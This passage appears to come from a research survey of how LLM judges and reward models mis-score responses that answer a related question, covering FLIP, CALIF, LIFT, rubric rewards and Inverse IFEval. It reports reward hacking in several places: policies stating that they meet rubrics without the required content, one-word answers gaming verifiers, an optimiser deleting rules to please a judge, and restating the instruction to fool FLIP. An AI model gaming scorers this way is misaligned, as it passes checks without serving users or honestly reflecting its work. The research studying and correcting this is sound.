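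One of Wang and colleagues' examples is the Focus prompt "Reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945", which has ten words, not counting articles. From the correct response, the model guessed a 29-word instruction to write a balanced analysis of the reasons for and against using the bombs. It shares eight words with the original, so its F1 is 16/39, or 0.41. From one of the wrong responses, the model guessed a 32-word instruction to write an overview of the shift in American public opinion. It shares seven words with the original, so its F1 is 14/42, or 0.33. (The paper reports 0.34 and 0.32, which don't match its stated rule but give the same order.) The gap is small because the second guess also contains "reasons for", "atomic" and "1945".

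Wang and colleagues found that counting shared words worked better for comparing instructions than the alternatives they tried. Averaged over four Qwen 3 models and four parts of RewardBench 2, accuracy was 37.4% with word overlap, 36.1% with a method based on word embeddings, and 31.8% when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 rated the similarity. They suggest that methods based on meaning rate related but different instructions as too similar. In one of their examples, a request for three causes of the French Revolution and a request for an overview that concentrates on its causes have similar embeddings but lower word overlap.

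FLIP's guessing step also matters. In a best-of-16 test on IFEval, a chatbot test with constraints that a program can check, FLIP's pick met all the constraints 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random pick and 52.3% for a pick made by comparing the instruction's words directly with the response.

### How FLIP compares with small judges

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and chance is 25%. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first over all prompts and then over only those from which the program could extract a verdict.

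| Method | Focus, all | Focus, readable | Precise IF, all | Precise IF, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading responses singly | 19.5 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 19.5 |
| Comparing pairs | 24.2 | 35.5 | 17.2 | 28.9 |
| Choosing from all four | 27.3 | 40.8 | 18.0 | 29.5 |
| FLIP | 59.6 | 61.3 | 23.3 | 29.0 |

FLIP scores three times as high on Focus as the judges that grade each response separately, but much of this gap comes from the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues count a tie for first place as an error, just like an unreadable verdict, while Malik and colleagues give partial credit for it. The judges' ratings from 1 to 10 often tie, while FLIP's F1 scores rarely do.

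The judges' below-chance scores therefore don't mean that they preferred off-topic responses. The clearest evidence comes from Mistral 7B. Its grades were readable 97.7% of the time, but its accuracy on the readable ones, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, was only 8.5%, compared with 25% for picking at random. It seems much more likely that Mistral gave most responses the same grade than that it preferred wrong answers to questions of every kind.

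The fairest comparison is with judges that choose one response from all four, because they can't produce tied grades. Counting only readable verdicts, these judges scored 40.8% on Focus, while FLIP scored 61.3% without seeing the responses side by side.

FLIP's advantage shrinks as judges get stronger. Among mid-sized models, it raised Qwen3-32B's Focus score from 56.2% to 76.3%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 63.8% to 68.1%. With GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, it gained less than two points, within sampling error. Small reward models trained in the ordinary way on good preference data also beat FLIP easily. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 79.5% on Focus and 40.0% on Precise IF. FLIP is most useful to a developer who has a small general model and no preference data.

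On Precise IF, where the wrong responses break one constraint, FLIP scores at chance, or just above it when only readable verdicts are counted, and does no better than the judges. Larger models don't help, since the best mid-sized one reached only 26.8%. On mathematics, where a wrong solution reveals the problem about as well as a right one does, FLIP also stays close to chance at every size, while Gemma 3 27B scored 59.2% with ordinary pairwise comparison.

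### Instructions that leave no trace

FLIP can only reward the parts of an instruction that a reader could infer from the response. The egg question shows how this can fail. The real instruction is "Name three egg-laying animals that are not birds", which has eight words, counting "egg-laying" as one. The guessed instructions below are invented.

| Response | Guessed instruction | Shared words | F1 |
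|---|---|---|---|
| "Platypus, sea turtle, salmon." | "List three aquatic animals" | 2 | 0.33 |
| Paragraph on how a platypus, a sea turtle and a salmon lay eggs | "Describe how three egg-laying animals reproduce" | 3 | 0.43 |
| Paragraph on how a robin, a penguin and an ostrich lay eggs | "Describe three egg-laying birds" | 3 | 0.50 |

The near miss scores higher because the terse list contains too little information about the question. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness when they say that FLIP needs responses with enough length and context. The more basic problem is that the words "not birds" can't be inferred from a correct answer, since many responses to prompts without that prohibition also don't mention birds. The bird paragraph even gains from the word "birds", which the overlap measure counts as a match although the instruction excludes birds.

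The same problem probably explains much of the result on Precise IF. Hardly any reader of an essay without the letter u would guess that the user had banned that letter. Some other constraints, such as an emoji after every sentence, are visible in the response, but the guessed instruction would have to mention them, and even then they would be only a few of its many words.

### Training with FLIP, and restated instructions

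Wang and colleagues also used FLIP as the reward in GRPO training. They started from a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B-Think from before its training with verifiers, took 12,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and sampled eight responses to each. The table compares FLIP with judges that grade from 1 to 10. IFBench here is the test for models, not the one for judges. The average also includes two sets of reasoning questions and one set of mathematics questions.

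| Source of reward | IFEval | IFBench (model test) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 75.4 | 18.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 78.0 | 19.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with FLIP | 81.3 | 20.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 78.2 | 19.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with FLIP | 78.6 | 20.1 | 64.9 |

FLIP beat the judge on all five tests with both models, by about one point on average. The consistency of the lead is more convincing than its size, because the smaller FLIP model beat the larger one by 2.7 points on IFEval for no obvious reason, and differences this large may be noise. Ties could again account for some of the lead, since in GRPO the policy gets no training signal when the judge gives all eight responses the same grade. None of the five tests measures whether the policy less often answers a related question instead of the one asked.

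The obvious way to cheat FLIP is to repeat the instruction in the response. If the bird paragraph began "Here are three egg-laying animals that are not birds", the model could recover the real instruction almost word for word, and the paragraph would score higher than any honest answer. Wang and colleagues tested a milder form of this attack by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into one of the wrong responses. This made FLIP less accurate, but it was still more accurate than ordinary judges given either the paraphrase or a planted command to choose that response.

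They also checked whether training taught the policy to exploit this weakness, and apparently it did not. The share of responses that copied the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it barely changed, from 34.3% to 35.3%. But they measured this after only 400 training steps of 24 prompts each, less than one pass through the data. A longer run would give the policy more chance to learn to exploit the weakness, particularly since the training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

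### Recovering the prompt's meaning instead of its words

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a similar idea to train a reward model. They represent each prompt by a list of numbers, $x$, taken from the middle of Llama 3 8B, and each response by a list of its 192 most active features, $u$. A simple linear decoder learns to predict the first from the second. The error of its prediction measures how poorly the response reveals the prompt:

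$$s(u,x) = \lVert Lu + b - x \rVert^2$$

The decoder's training data has four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, written by different models. The four responses vary in style and mostly share what the prompt asked for, so the decoder should learn to rely on the shared part. This worked better than using 80,000 prompts with one response each.

The error then enters the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model, where $c$ marks the chosen response and $r$ the rejected one, and $k$ sets the strength of the effect:

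$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher. Ordinary training would widen that gap with a strength of 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. If the chosen response reveals the prompt better, making the second term −1, the strength rises to 0.50. If it reveals the prompt less well, making the term +1, the strength falls to 0.12. The reward model therefore learns most from pairs in which people preferred the response that reveals the prompt better. In the 9-billion-parameter version, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

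It's less clear how much the decoder helps with near misses. Lu and colleagues tested it on 300 preference pairs. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the chosen response in a different style with the same facts, the decoder favoured the original in 87.7% of cases. It favoured the chosen response over the rejected one only about half the time. They take this as a sign that the decoder adds information that preference labels lack, but it may also just mean that both responses in most of these pairs attempt the same task and reveal the prompt equally well. Few of the test pairs were designed to differ in task, so the 87.7% shows resistance to changes in style but not an ability to tell the task from a similar one.

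Recovering the prompt from the response also works poorly when a good response should not reflect the prompt. When a request is dangerous, a refusal looks off-topic next to a detailed answer. Wang and colleagues left safety questions out of their tests for this reason, and Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term when it conflicts too strongly with the label.

### Which near misses each method catches

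Scorers' mistakes on near misses are easiest to fix when the response answers a different question, and several unrelated methods fix many of these mistakes. Adding a few sentences about priorities to a capable judge's prompt recovers most of the lost accuracy. A small judge does better when asked to guess the instruction from the response than when asked for a verdict. Reward models need suitable training pairs, and answers to similar instructions help more than randomly mismatched answers. The success of such different methods suggests that the models usually had access to the information they needed, but that ordinary prompts and preference data did little to make them use it.

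Responses that give the familiar answer to an altered question are harder to catch, especially for methods that reconstruct the instruction from the response. For example, if a riddle compares two pounds of feathers with a pound of bricks, a response explaining that they weigh the same would lead FLIP to guess the usual riddle. That guess differs from the altered riddle by only a word or two, so it would score an F1 of about 0.86. Having the judge write its own criteria and reference answer is more promising, since this corrected GPT-4's preference for answers that used ordinary arithmetic on base-9 problems.

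No method that works on the whole response has been shown to catch a single broken requirement reliably. Such a response still reveals the task, fits the topic and may differ from a correct one by only a few letters. Splitting the instruction into its requirements and checking them one at a time does help. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a checklist improved the rankings of weaker judges more than those of strong ones. Developers have also begun to use such checklists as training rewards. A judge with a checklist still has to count letters correctly, though, and a short program does this more dependably than any of these prompts.

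## What happens when models are trained or selected with these scorers

A scorer's mistake lowers its benchmark accuracy only slightly, but it can do more damage when the scorer is used to pick responses or train a policy, because both processes favor whatever the scorer overrates. The damage depends mainly on how often the policy produces on-topic responses that fail the instruction and how much extra reward those responses get.

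### How a small error grows

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to the egg question are about birds, and the scorer ranks those answers above every correct one. In best-of-N sampling, the user then gets a correct answer only if none of the $N$ samples is a near miss. If $p$ is the share of near misses, the chance of returning one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1$, best-of-4 returns a near miss 34% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 81% of the time. Picking a response at random would return one only 10% of the time, so selecting with the scorer gives much worse results, and taking more samples makes them worse still.

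A scorer that always ranks near misses above correct answers is an extreme case. If a scorer ranks only a quarter of near misses above the correct answers and the rest below, best-of-16 still returns a near miss 33% of the time. If it ranks all of them above the correct answers but the policy writes near misses only 1% of the time, the figure is 15%.

In training, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy usually limits the damage. It normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute this, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become and averages this over the new policy's responses. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

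$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy and the coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

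The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose every near miss earns 1 point more than every correct answer, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The odds of a near miss then grow by a factor of $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. If near misses start at 10% of responses, their odds rise from 10 to 90 to about 74 to 90, which is a share of about 45%.

It stops at 45% because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. At 45%, the average reward has risen by 0.35 and the penalty is 0.20, for a net gain of 0.15. At 80%, the reward would have risen by 0.70, but the penalty would be 0.68, for a net gain of only 0.02.

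For a given starting share, only the ratio of the reward advantage to the coefficient matters, so an advantage of 0.1 with a coefficient of 0.05 also gives 45%. If the policy begins with one near miss in a thousand, the same ratio raises the share only to 0.7%. A real run may stop well short of the exact solution, particularly for rare responses. With groups of eight responses, as GRPO often uses, a policy that writes 10% near misses produces at least one in 57% of groups. At one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups contain a near miss, and in the rest the scorer has none to reward.

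### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how a scorer ranks responses to the same prompt. Developers often check a judge in a way that doesn't measure this, by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how misleading that check can be. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and the highest grade decided which response to keep. The study measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved:

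$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's average} - \text{random average}}{\text{best possible average} - \text{random average}}$$

If random picks have an average quality of 0.60, the best possible picks 0.80 and the judge's picks 0.70, recovery is 50%.

GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But its recovery was only 21.0%, and it picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

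Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and two responses to the same prompt got the same grade about two thirds of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking it to compare the responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The improvement was less dependable when the judge had to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

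The reference scores came with the dataset, and any errors in them would make the judge look worse than it is. They also measure general quality, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-5 picks a near miss. The study's remedy could even make a weak judge worse on near misses, since Jeong and colleagues found that judges made fewer errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs when they saw one response at a time. A judge that grades each response separately but on a finer scale, as theirs did, might avoid both problems.

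Malik and colleagues ran a larger selection test with reward models, which rarely give two responses the same score. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices. The correlation was lower for Focus, the part of the benchmark with answers to altered prompts. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven tests directly measures the same skill as Focus. The high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence about near misses. Wen and colleagues' best-of-8 test is more relevant, and it showed only modest differences between scorers.

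### Training against reward models

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. They scored the trained policies on nine standard tests, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1. The table shows five of the reward models.

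| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

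Very bad reward models ruined the policy, but among decent ones, a higher benchmark score hardly improved it. Nine reward models came from the policy's own model family and were trained on the same kind of prompts that PPO used. Their RewardBench 2 averages ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model built on Llama had the highest benchmark score and was the best of all 17 at selecting responses, but training with it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's starting point and the policy, and they advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the model.

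The Focus scores of these reward models did not predict the results either. The reward model behind the best policy ranked the right response first on only 57.4% of Focus prompts, while one that got 93.7% produced a policy scoring 57.0. These results don't show that errors on near misses are harmless. The second reward model was trained on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, which probably explains its weaker result. More importantly, none of the nine tests measures whether a policy has started to answer questions close to the one asked. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, so any decline later in training wouldn't appear in the results.

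### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

Splitting an instruction into a list of requirements should make it harder for an on-topic response that fails the instruction to earn a high reward, because the judge has to consider a requirement such as "not birds" separately. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) proposes training on such lists. Each requirement should cover one aspect of quality and be objective enough to check easily. A language model wrote better lists by most measures when it could see candidate responses as well as the instruction, presumably because the responses show how an answer can go wrong.

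In early experiments, however, rewarding checklist completion sometimes led models to write a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. For the egg question, that might be "This answer names three animals, confirms that each lays eggs, and excludes birds." A lenient judge could tick every item even though the response names no animals. This is the closest reported case to a policy drifting toward a neighbouring task, since describing an answer is a different task from giving one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also mentions a 2023 project that addressed a similar problem by adding three hand-picked instructions to its reward model in every case.

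*OPD Before RL* (2026) measured a related failure on science problems. The researchers first trained one policy to imitate a stronger model's responses, which were written to satisfy the rubrics, and then trained it on rubric scores from a Qwen3-32B judge. Its responses increasingly included statements that they met the rubric, without the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of responses for such statements. When the researchers changed the same judge's prompt to rule out credit for these statements alone and regraded the flagged responses, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

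The judge could therefore recognise the failure once its prompt mentioned it, much as GPT-4 could on LLMBar. The policy's earlier training also mattered. A second policy had learned from feedback on its own responses before the same kind of reinforcement learning. Its responses triggered the search only 1.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it correctly, because it may omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after training with a strong judge. Three frontier models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original version on 78.4% when they judged without it. Qualities the rubric leaves out, such as relevance, accuracy and brevity, can get worse while the rubric score rises.

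*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result in clinical consultations. Rubric training raised coverage of relevant content by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. The result held for two model sizes and in every repetition. Two judges from different model families, neither shown a rubric, also preferred the model without rubric training, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

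Training with a judge doesn't always go wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which a small Qwen policy's reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy never found answers that the judge overrated on average. But the run was short, and its questions had an answer key. In an open-ended request, a judge may still overlook a requirement even if it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

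### An optimiser that learned a judge's vocabulary

Optimisation can exploit a judge even if no model's weights change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise the second model's scores. In some tests, a judge compared the reviewing model's explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge tended to look for particular terms, and it rejected at least one correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing.

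Without being told which terms the judge favoured, the optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

The judge's error resembles that of relevance judges that accept passages containing the query's words. A judge that makes this error on a few items can end up making it on nearly all of them, since the optimiser can exploit the error repeatedly after finding it once. Wahi reports a similar case in which a data error had labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The judge therefore penalised the model for correctly pointing out the omission, and the optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the model's instructions.

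These are one engineer's observations from production systems, based on single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Rewriting a prompt also differs from training a policy, because a single edit can change every later response at once. The case still shows that optimisation can find a judge's preference for certain words without anyone designing adversarial examples.

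### When the reward checks only the constraint

Since judges often miscount words and letters, developers use programs called verifiers to count them instead. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain, a training set whose rewards come from verifiers. Good writing can't raise a verifier's score, but the verifier also doesn't check whether the response gives the user what they wanted. If the egg question came with a limit of five words, a word counter would give full marks to "Platypus, sea turtle, salmon", "Robin, penguin, ostrich" and "Eggs".

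Training on this kind of reward produces the opposite of the usual near miss, which stays close to the task but breaks a requirement, as the bird paragraph does. "Eggs" meets the stated limit but abandons the task. Two papers from October 2026 examine this failure in detail.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used GRPO to train five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints that a program can check. The share of prompts on which the models met the constraints of IFBench (the test for models) rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on average, but the quality of their answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

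One test prompt asks for an explanation of a piece of code and forbids using any word more than five times. The untrained policy met this constraint with a short, sensible explanation. After training, its whole answer was "config". Another prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with an unusual symbol in place of bullet points. The trained policy used the symbol correctly but listed only the four names. That answer would suit someone who asked only for a list of the terms, so a verifier reward can also produce ordinary near misses.

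Training lowered the quality of answers even where the policies had nothing left to gain from the verifier. Quality fell by 1.26 points on prompts where a policy passed the check both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where it failed before and passed afterwards. The drop in quality was greatest for constraints on individual words, which were also the hardest for the untrained policies.

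Yoon and colleagues see the same pattern in the public OLMo 3 models. In three matched pairs, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning with verifiers met more constraints than the checkpoint before it but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so they can't isolate the cause here as they can in their own training runs.

### How CALIF puts the request back into the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response, then

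$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \times p(c \mid x, y)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and the formula leaves out a term that is the same for every response. The first factor is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, and the second is the chance that it meets the constraints. A verifier measures only the second, so "Config" gets a perfect score even though it is a very unlikely answer to the request.

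One estimate of the missing factor is the average log-probability, $\ell(y; x)$, that the starting policy assigns to the response's tokens when given the request without the constraints. For the smallest policy, this average fell from −1.50 before training (a typical probability of about 22% per token) to −5.91 after verifier-only training (about 0.3%).

Adding this likelihood directly to the reward created a new problem. The smallest policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict, and its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 word-pieces. Yoon and colleagues therefore propose CALIF, which rewards a response only for staying within a range. The lower limit, $\ell_0$, is the likelihood of the starting policy's own response to the full prompt. The upper limit, $\ell_1$, is that of its response to the request without constraints. With $v$ as the share of constraints met,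 the reward in the usual case is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response in the middle range that meets no constraints also gets 0. Suppose the limits are −1.9 and −1.2. A proper explanation of the code that meets the constraint and has a likelihood of −1.5 gets 1.1. "Config", at −6, gets 1.0, and a repetitive answer at −0.7 gets 0. If all the responses in a GRPO group pass the verifier and none is above the upper limit, the 0.1 bonus is the only difference between their rewards.

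The table shows results for the smallest policy on IFBench (the test for models).

| Reward | Constraints met, % | Quality, 1 to 10 | Length in word-pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier only, KL coefficient of 0.05 | 23.0 | 3.98 | not reported |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
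| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The third row shows the weakness of relying on a KL penalty. Increasing the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.05 preserved answer quality but prevented nearly all of the improvement in following constraints. The penalty restricts any movement away from the starting policy, whether helpful or harmful. CALIF preserved answer quality and kept about a third of the gain in constraints met.

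Across all five configurations, CALIF raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. CALIF also beat the starting policy on 40 of 45 measures from three other benchmarks, which use checklists and cover more than mechanical constraints. Verifier-only training beat the starting policy on only 14 of those measures.

Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a language model's ratings, giving the 0.1 bonus to responses that this judge rated above its average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tulu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 with CALIF, but met slightly fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge used the same prompt as the final quality ratings, which gave it an advantage on that measure. CALIF's main advantage is that it doesn't need a second model.

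It is less clear that CALIF would catch a fluent answer to a related but different question. It averages likelihood over tokens, and most words in a paragraph about robins are easy to predict from the words before them, so the paragraph could still score well. If the request is "Name three egg-laying animals" and "not birds" is a separate constraint, birds are a very likely answer to the request alone. Only the verifier could reject them, and it would need a list of birds to do so.

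### How LIFT rewards the content

The second paper, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), changes the training tasks. Each LIFT task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. Constraints apply to particular sections. For example, a task might require the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official tournament. Programs check the first two requirements, and an LLM judge checks the third. For tasks with an outline, following it counts for 10% of the reward, and the other constraints, including those on content, share the remaining 90%.

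Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either IFTrain or their own LIFT-Train. On IFTrain, the reward had reached its maximum by step 180, and the median answer to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of all answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. When a prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the policy answered "China" and received the full reward.

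On LIFT-Train, the median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer under 30 words received a high reward. The table shows percentage scores at step 180.

| Test | Starting policy | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench (model test) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

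Each policy improved most on the test whose scoring resembled its own reward. The differences are small on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which don't closely resemble either training set. They are in the expected direction, but LIFT-Train's gains of less than a point could easily be noise. A developer looking only at IFBench would have seen a 16-point rise while the policy was learning to write one-word answers.

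The two training sets also differ in their prompts and requested document length. As a partial control, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version of LIFT without outlines, which looks more like IFTrain but still rewards content. Answers did not collapse there either, so the content reward probably prevented the collapse.

LIFT's judge would still accept many near misses. People checked 305 of its content judgments and found that 78 of the passages failed their requirement. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 45 of those 78, and it accepted 68 when given the whole document and the full prompt instead of the relevant section. So the judge reliably rejects "China" but often accepts a passage that is on the right subject but misses the required point. Training against this judge could replace empty answers with ones that are merely on topic, and the benchmark would not reveal this because the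 same judge scores it.

### An experiment that would measure the drift

Neither these runs nor FLIP's training runs measured whether a policy drifts toward neighbouring tasks, and no published run appears to have done so directly. Answer length, rubric scores and general quality can all change for reasons other than drift.

A direct test would train the same policy against two scorers that differ mainly in this error. The weak scorer could be a reward model trained on ordinary AI-labelled preferences, like the Tulu-trained ones that miss about a quarter of Focus prompts. The repaired scorer would start from the same model and use the same data, plus pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction. The same writers should produce both responses in those pairs, or the scorer might learn to recognise a writer's style. Both scorers should also come from the policy's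 own model family, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch alone can spoil training.

Each test prompt $x_i$ would have a neighbour $x'_i$ whose correct answer is wrong for $x_i$, such as "Name three egg-laying birds" for the egg question. The starting policy should already answer $x'_i$ instead of $x_i$ on perhaps 5% to 20% of attempts, because training can hardly amplify an error that never occurs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a useful schedule, grading a policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracking the gap between their scores.

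At each check, a separate model would read every response without its prompt and write the instruction $\hat{x}_i$ that the response seems to answer. FLIP uses this method as a reward, but here it would serve only as a measurement, so the policy would have no incentive to exploit it. If $d$ is a measure of how much two instructions differ in meaning, the drift at step $t$ is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d\big(\hat{x}_{i,t},\, x_i\big) - d\big(\hat{x}_{i,t},\, x'_i\big)\Big]$$

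A response whose reconstructed instruction is 0.4 from the real one and 0.1 from the neighbour contributes +0.3 to $D_t$. If $D_t$ rises with the weak scorer but not with the repaired one, the policy has learned the weak scorer's error. If it rises equally with both, something else in the training is causing the rise.

Reconstruction works poorly for short answers and for prohibitions that leave no trace in the response, so the experiment needs a second measure. A judge could read the response alongside both instructions, in random order, and choose which one the response answers better. People should check a sample of these choices, since the judge may make the same mistakes as the scorer. About 700 test prompts per policy would usually be enough to distinguish a policy that answers the neighbouring instruction 10% of the time from one that does so 15% of the time. Distinguishing 10% from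 13% would take about 1,800. Each scorer would also need several runs, because results can differ between runs with the same scorer.

The experiment could also test the KL calculation. Before training, the researchers would record how often the policy answers the neighbouring question and how much extra reward it gets for doing so. From these two numbers, the formula predicts the share of near misses that training should eventually produce. If the trained policy's actual share were much higher, that would suggest it had found near misses that the scorer overrates even more than those it wrote at the start.

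## Finished models that answer a more familiar question than the one asked

If scorers reward on-topic responses that fail the instruction during training, we would expect some released models to answer a more familiar question than the one asked. Many do, though some of the newest rarely do. A scorer isn't necessarily the cause, because pretraining and fine-tuning could also produce this behaviour.

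### Instructions that go against training habits

For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed the habits that fine-tuning data usually teaches, such as tidy formatting and correct answers, and wrote instructions that conflict with them. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives English scores in percent for OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which ("thinking") reasons at length before answering.

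| Kind of instruction | What the prompt demands | o3 | Qwen3, thinking | Qwen3, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Noticing that a question is faulty, for instance that every option is wrong | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | A set number of typos | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Working code with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
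| Deliberately incorrect answers | Getting exactly five of ten easy questions right | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | A standard problem with a different question at the end | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn modification | Following the last of several requests in one prompt | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answering from a passage that contains a false statement | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

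Instructional induction most closely resembles a near miss. In one example, Abby and Bob run along a 400-metre path at 3 and 5 metres per second until they reach the end, and the user asks how far each of them ran. Both ran 400 metres, but the speeds make the question look like the usual exercise about who finishes first. Another prompt says that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, gives a lot of data on drag and acceleration, and then asks for the car's weight. Claude Opus 4 solved an equation of motion and answered 91 kilograms.

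An LLM judge scores the replies against written criteria for each question. Zhang and colleagues' first judge matched the experts' verdicts 88% of the time. They raised this to 98% by choosing a separate judge model and prompt layout for each kind of instruction.

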